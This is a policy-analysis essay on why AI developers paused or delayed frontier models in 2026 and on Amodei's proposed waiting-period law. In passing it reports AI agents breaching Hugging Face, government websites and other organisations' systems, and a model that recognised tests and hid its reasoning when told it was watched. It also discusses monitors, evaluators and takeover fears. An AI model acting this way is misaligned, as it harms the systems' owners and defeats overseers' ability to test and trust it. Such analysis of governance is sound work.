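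The concerns came from inside the company, and the public does not seem to have known about them before OpenAI decided on the delay. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the decision. This order of events fits the private-knowledge explanation, but OpenAI was already under heavy pressure. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) adds that the company's president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. The delay may have helped OpenAI by sparing him from having to defend a launch there.

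OpenAI probably also had less to lose by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra than it would have had by holding back its predecessor. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI risked losing only those who wanted the improvements. A developer whose current models had fallen behind its rivals' would have lost more by waiting.

These two delays had no announced end date. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

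### Pressure after the disclosures

Politicians responded quickly to the Hugging Face breach. Members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, and Rep. Lieu's office was still promoting the bill after the first Astra announcement in August. The Federal Trade Commission also began an inquiry into AI developers. But in September, President Trump publicly rejected limits on AI development, saying he was more worried about losing America's lead over China. Developers that month had reason to expect investigations but not a strict new law.

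Pressure from staff is harder to separate from the companies' own views. Many Anthropic employees signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development, but some of the company's senior leaders signed it too, so it was not simply a protest against management. A researcher resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, and the company later disclosed a fourth hacking incident. The resignation may have hastened that disclosure, but the order of events is the only evidence for this.

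After Amodei called for slower development in September, Altman and Elon Musk supported him. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed examples of misbehaviour. Several competitors had already admitted similar failures, which probably made each new admission less embarrassing.

There is little sign of pressure from customers or investors. OpenAI and Anthropic do not cite lost business as a reason in their accounts of the summer's pauses. Anthropic went public on 19 November, less than four months after it disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors may have wanted more caution, but they still funded the company.

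Most of this pressure came too late to cause the first pauses, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already stopped their tests by 23 July. Anthropic began its review the day the Kill Switch Act was introduced, but it attributes the review to OpenAI's disclosure, and the bill is unlikely to have prompted it so quickly. Outside pressure is a more plausible influence on what OpenAI did in late September.

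### Which explanation fits best

| Case | When the developer learned | When the public learned | First known restraint | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | February–March | 26 March, through a leak | Restricted release planned by 26 March | 63 days from the announcement until the public got a newer model of the same class |
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | Late May (one team); 19–20 July (security staff) | 21 July | 19 July | Two weeks for training models meant for deployment; at most 39 days for the largest run |
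| Anthropic's breaches | 23–24 July | 30 July | 23 July | Several weeks for outside tests and some training |
| Meta's breach | Late July | 5 August | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's breach | End of July | 18 September | None reported | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 August | 7 August | 7 August | 25 days until OpenAI judged it safe to release; strongest cyber functions restricted for longer |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | 28 September | By 28 September | No announced end |

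In all five cases where the date of the developer's first restraint is known, the developer acted on or before the day the public learned of that particular danger. This is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the publicity explanation, in which a company continues until outsiders object. The timing better fits the explanation that developers acted on private knowledge.

However, a developer can also respond to publicity it expects. OpenAI knew that Hugging Face was investigating, and Anthropic had to tell the organisations its models had broken into, any of which could have gone public. A company also looks more responsible if it announces a pause along with bad news. The dates would be the same whether it paused out of concern about the danger or because it expected criticism.

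Private knowledge of the risks also does not explain all the cases. OpenAI continued its tests in May despite what it knew, and Google neither disclosed promptly nor showed any visible restraint. The developers that acted quickly had senior staff who understood the danger and thought it serious enough to justify stopping. For GPT-6 Astra, they also had a written threshold for when to act.

Fear of regulation is the least convincing explanation for the early cases. Anthropic planned to restrict Mythos Preview before the government had held back any frontier model, and it kept its February and April precautions from the public for months, which was an unlikely way to impress officials. The explanation is more plausible after the June orders. OpenAI's managers presumably took the possibility of a suspension more seriously in August or September than in the spring, though nobody knows how likely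 they thought it was.

The best evidence that disclosure matters is its effect on other developers. OpenAI's statement led Anthropic to find breaches it had missed for three months, and Irregular warned Google and Meta soon after Anthropic contacted it. A public incident report can therefore lead to restraint at companies it does not mention, because they learn what to look for. This worked within two days at Anthropic without a legal requirement, but it depended on OpenAI describing the failure in enough detail for others to recognise it.

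These cases probably make developers look more careful than they are. Companies like to reveal restraint they exercised in private, as Anthropic did in August, but have little reason to reveal a danger they knew about and ignored. Google's breaches became public only because a newspaper asked. If the allegations in California's lawsuit are true, this comparison leaves out most of the occasions when OpenAI lost control of its agents, and any response the company made.

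## Anthropic's delay of November 2026 and the proposed legal waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed work on its next generation of models, and he asked Congress to make every frontier developer slow down in similar ways. Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks and also put a hold on releases, for which it gave no end date. Many press reports merged the company's measures into a single delay. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six weeks to a public release. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) separates the pretraining delay from the hold on releases.

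| Measure | What it holds back | Length | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January | Enough progress on security and alignment, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Release hold | General release of new frontier models | No date given | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
| Limit on internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by staff | No date given | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
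| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days after training | The 14 days run out |

Staff cannot use a model before pretraining, so the model that Anthropic limited internally must be an earlier one than the model it postponed.

The pretraining delay is easier to measure than most because Amodei named both the original month and the new one. But he named the original month only as it was ending, and a critic on X accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the slip as restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an anonymous commentary hostile to the essay, contains some evidence against this charge. It reports that in late October Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its share prospectus, and had said the reason was to better protect its model weights from theft. Investors can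 sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong motive to describe the delay accurately.

It is too early to tell whether the delay will postpone a release, since Anthropic could make up the time later. Its staff reassignments may matter more. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company has moved dozens of technical employees from model development to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are following. Work on more capable models will presumably go more slowly without them, even after pretraining begins.

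The release delay is the most direct restraint. Anthropic pushed back some launches because it found that its classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. In effect, it did what its original Responsible Scaling Policy had promised, although it had dropped that promise nine months earlier. Anthropic did not name the models or their planned launch dates, so outsiders cannot measure the delay or judge how dangerous the models are.

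The other two measures restrict what Anthropic does with a model it already has, which a delay in release would not affect. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### From transparency to binding limits

In June 2025, Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and asked Congress for a national transparency standard, Quartz reported in *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. A year later, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless costs and missed the real risks. Disclosure would provide evidence for better rules later. He thought Claude Mythos Preview had now supplied that evidence, at least for cybersecurity.

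His June proposal would require outside tests of models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks, but only on those four grounds and with protection against political favouritism.

Amodei published this essay on 10 June, according to The Next Web. Two days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department published no assessment of the danger, and its order lacked protections that the essay had described.

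Anthropic had also published a paper on 5 June that suggested a coordinated slowdown. The company said the leading developers would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine. Some suspicion was reasonable, because Anthropic had filed confidentially for its stock market listing four days before the paper came out, although warning that the industry may need to pause could deter investors.

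By September, Amodei wanted to slow the improvement of models as well as test them. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI was contributing more to the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time, but he now thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

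This sequence fits the formal case for speed caps, in which better information helps a regulator set a better limit. It gives less support to the idea that disclosure alone is enough. Amodei had backed disclosure laws more readily than most of his competitors, but still concluded that they had to lead to something stronger.

### The five parts of the proposed law

The November proposal would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

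- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the dangers each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. It would also disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or a private organisation that it licenses, would test models and could block their release or further internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
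- **A waiting period.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Capability thresholds.** Beyond certain levels of ability, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety and security.

Each of the limits depends on disclosure. Officials cannot enforce a waiting period without knowing when training ended and what the company has done with the model since. A risk assessment would give them notice of a training run that outsiders might otherwise hear of months later. They would use test results to check whether a model had passed a threshold.

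Embedded evaluators are the main check on what the company reports. Amodei bases the idea on banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Infobae's *Cuando la IA corre más rápido que el derecho* (2026) says evaluators would have a desk, a badge, a company computer and permissions similar to those of internal risk teams. Anthropic has started with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. The blogger thezvi argues that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because developers also want to protect trade secrets. A law could give evaluators the right to see this material and require them to keep it confidential.

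The same blogger doubts that risk reports would restrain a company determined to evade them. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 but treats another, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as its real policy. A company with worse intentions could write an impressive report for officials and base its decisions on something else.

The power to block also needs a rule for uncertain results. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that testers found OpenAI's Astra recognised about half the time that it was in a test, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. Amodei's June essay is unclear about who would have to prove what in such a case. He wrote that officials should stop a model that fails to meet high safety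 standards, which suggests that the developer must prove safety. But his list of proposals lets officials act if they determine that the risks are unacceptable, which suggests that they must prove danger. American drug law shifted the burden of proof from officials towards drug companies in 1962, and far fewer new drugs reached the market afterwards.

For the fifth part, Amodei considered having Congress either limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research or block training and deployment until safeguards catch up. He prefers the second method because it rewards safety work. A limit on computing power slows careful and careless companies alike, while a block lets the company that finishes its safeguards first move ahead first. This only encourages safety work if the tests are hard to game, since a company could otherwise earn the same reward by making its model look safe.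 Amodei suggests that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted.

He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the federal rules. OpenAI's June 2026 plan would instead have overridden state laws.

### How much a waiting period would slow research

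A waiting period does not stop research. The company's staff continue with their older models, so the delay depends on how much the new model would have helped. If it makes research k times as fast as before, and the company must wait w days before using it, the next model arrives later by

w × (1 − 1/k) days,

provided that the wait ends before the next model is finished.

| Increase in research speed from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
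|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8 days |
| 25% | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

A wait therefore slows research only a little while AI contributes little to it, and slows it more as AI's contribution grows. If new models eventually did nearly all the useful work, each one would have to wait before it could start work on its successor. A 90-day wait would then allow at most about four generations a year, and Anthropic's 14-day wait about 26. The longer wait seems much better suited to Amodei's purpose of keeping people involved and giving them time to study each model.

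The shorter wait is mainly useful for testing whether the rule can work. Anthropic exempts safety and security research, which can be hard to distinguish from capability research. Better methods for making a model follow instructions, for example, also make it more useful for writing code. A company could also avoid a legal waiting period by improving its models in small steps, so that no model is "significantly more capable" than the last, or by using a model for research before declaring its training complete. An evaluator inside the company would be much more likely to notice this than an official reading quarterly reports.

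Like the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, the wait would not delay a public release.

### Whether visible restraint spreads

Amodei hopes that responsible practices at one company will push others to adopt them. The best evidence that this can happen is that Altman promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI soon after Anthropic committed to them on 12 September. Musk replied only that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

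On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei sees similarities between the accord and his plan for embedded evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Amodei's November proposals go further, with mandatory testing, risk assessments for internal models and limits on AI that improves itself.

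OpenAI responded to the same concerns hours after Amodei published his November essay. Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raising those limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman and Brockman did not announce a new delay. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes them as calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

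OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N words (strictly, fragments of words), its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between eight equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious weakness in a safety threshold, because further training could make a model much better at hacking with little change in its perplexity. In *ModelTalk*, a discussion between Schneider, Lambert and Sun, Lambert argues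 that nobody can measure the frontier at all, although he still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause.

Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures over time, even though they are commercially sensitive, and complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether competitors follow comparable standards. Fudenberg and Koh's game describes this situation, and in it companies can sustain restraint more easily if they can see each other's progress. But OpenAI calculates the figures with internal code, so a competitor would have to take them on trust. Diario TI adds that Altman and Brockman did not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Altman and Brockman want the industry to agree on standards, while Amodei wants a law.

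There is less sign of restraint at Google. Freedom Bunker reports that the company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest gains on 29 November. These events came after the September essay that Hassabis had supported, but before Anthropic announced its November measures, so they are not evidence of how Google responded to those measures. Anthropic also continued to update Fable and Mythos that autumn. Dianne Penn, one of its product managers, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing".

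Oversight and a shared vocabulary have spread so far, but there is little evidence that one company's delay has caused another's. OpenAI did pause work on its most capable models in September, but it did so after an incident of its own.

There are no reliable public figures on how many customers companies gained or lost through these delays. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", but gives no number. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos models, but he is again the only source.

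Investors did not punish Anthropic for the November announcement, and its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But investors may have had other reasons to buy. The shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, and Nolan reports weekend rumours, not confirmed by Anthropic, that the company had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Such rumours could make the company look more valuable and also make its delay look more necessary.

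### Why companies cannot simply agree to pause

If the main drawback of waiting is that competitors continue, the obvious solution is for everyone to wait together. In July, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made the letter easier to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down is a good response. They favour preparing now with policies that would do little harm if the danger proved smaller than expected.

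American antitrust law is one obstacle to using such tools. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. A court might be more tolerant of a shared safety standard than of an agreed date for a pause, but companies that adopted one would still take a legal risk.

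Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that his September plan includes an antitrust waiver for developers in democratic countries. Congress has protected some voluntary agreements from antitrust claims under the Defense Production Act. The companies could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. These antitrust problems don't apply to Anthropic's six-week delay, which it chose alone, or to a delay that a federal law requires. Antitrust law also allows competitors to lobby together for such a law.

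In their 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett of the research organisation GovAI proposed a scheme in which dangerous test results would trigger a wider pause.

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the danger and put safeguards in place.
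5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, a formal agreement between developers, a single auditor that tests all their models, or law. Public pressure is the easiest to start but also the easiest to ignore. An agreement raises the antitrust problem most directly, and a shared auditor might not remove it, because a court could see the auditor as a go-between for the companies. A law avoids the problem and resembles Amodei's capability thresholds.

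The third step makes the scheme more ambitious than any developer's own safety framework, because one company's disclosure would limit the others. Something similar happened informally in July, when OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to stop its cybersecurity tests. A fixed rule, though, would give a leading company a reason not to test, and might give a company that had fallen behind a reason to report a failure that stopped everyone. Mandatory tests by outsiders would reduce both incentives.

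### Objections to the proposed law

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let established developers shape regulation and keep newcomers out. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's related argument that industries often gain control of the regulation meant to restrain them. The proposed law would exempt companies far from the frontier, but a newcomer would face its full requirements just as it started to compete. The waiting period is less favourable to incumbents because, depending on how Congress defined "significantly more capable", it might bind the leader but not a company still catching up. Amodei's insistence on keeping liability for harm also makes it less likely that he wants protection, since a shield against lawsuits would be very valuable to a large developer.

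Le Pogam also worries about the regulator. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off, though Amodei's June proposal did include safeguards against arbitrary decisions. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is good evidence that the danger is real, but it also weakens the case for leaving the law as it is, because officials needed no new law to issue it. A statute that required an independent assessment and limited the grounds for such orders could give developers more protection than they have now. It would help less if the courts were slow, since even a short suspension can remove a product at a crucial moment.

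A third group of critics expects China to benefit. The law would bind only American companies, and Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the American companies would otherwise produce a new generation every 120 days. By the formula above, a 90-day wait would put them about 48 days further behind schedule each year if each new model raised research speed by a quarter, and about 100 days if each model doubled that speed. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a six-month lead would last nearly four years in the first case and less than two in the second. The lead could shrink more slowly than this, because Chinese companies also learn from American models and would have less to copy.

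Amodei's main answer is to limit China's access to advanced chips while the United States slows down. This may make cooperation harder, since the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The New Indian Express argues that he should focus more on sharing evidence of danger. It cites the game by Roussel and colleagues, in which a lagging country stops racing when it thinks a catastrophe would be worse, not because it has fewer chips. Incident reports could therefore give other countries a reason to slow down, which export controls cannot. Verification would remain difficult because a data centre training a successor model looks much like one serving customers. The White House has at least arranged an incident hotline with China.

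Other critics think the whole plan is too weak. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. The critics' concern about speed has some support. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that rate lasted, a company that lost six weeks every year would still make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92.

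Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he has not said what evidence would change his mind, which makes this promise hard to rely on. He also has not said clearly whether he would support a pause that included China, which would remove his first objection.
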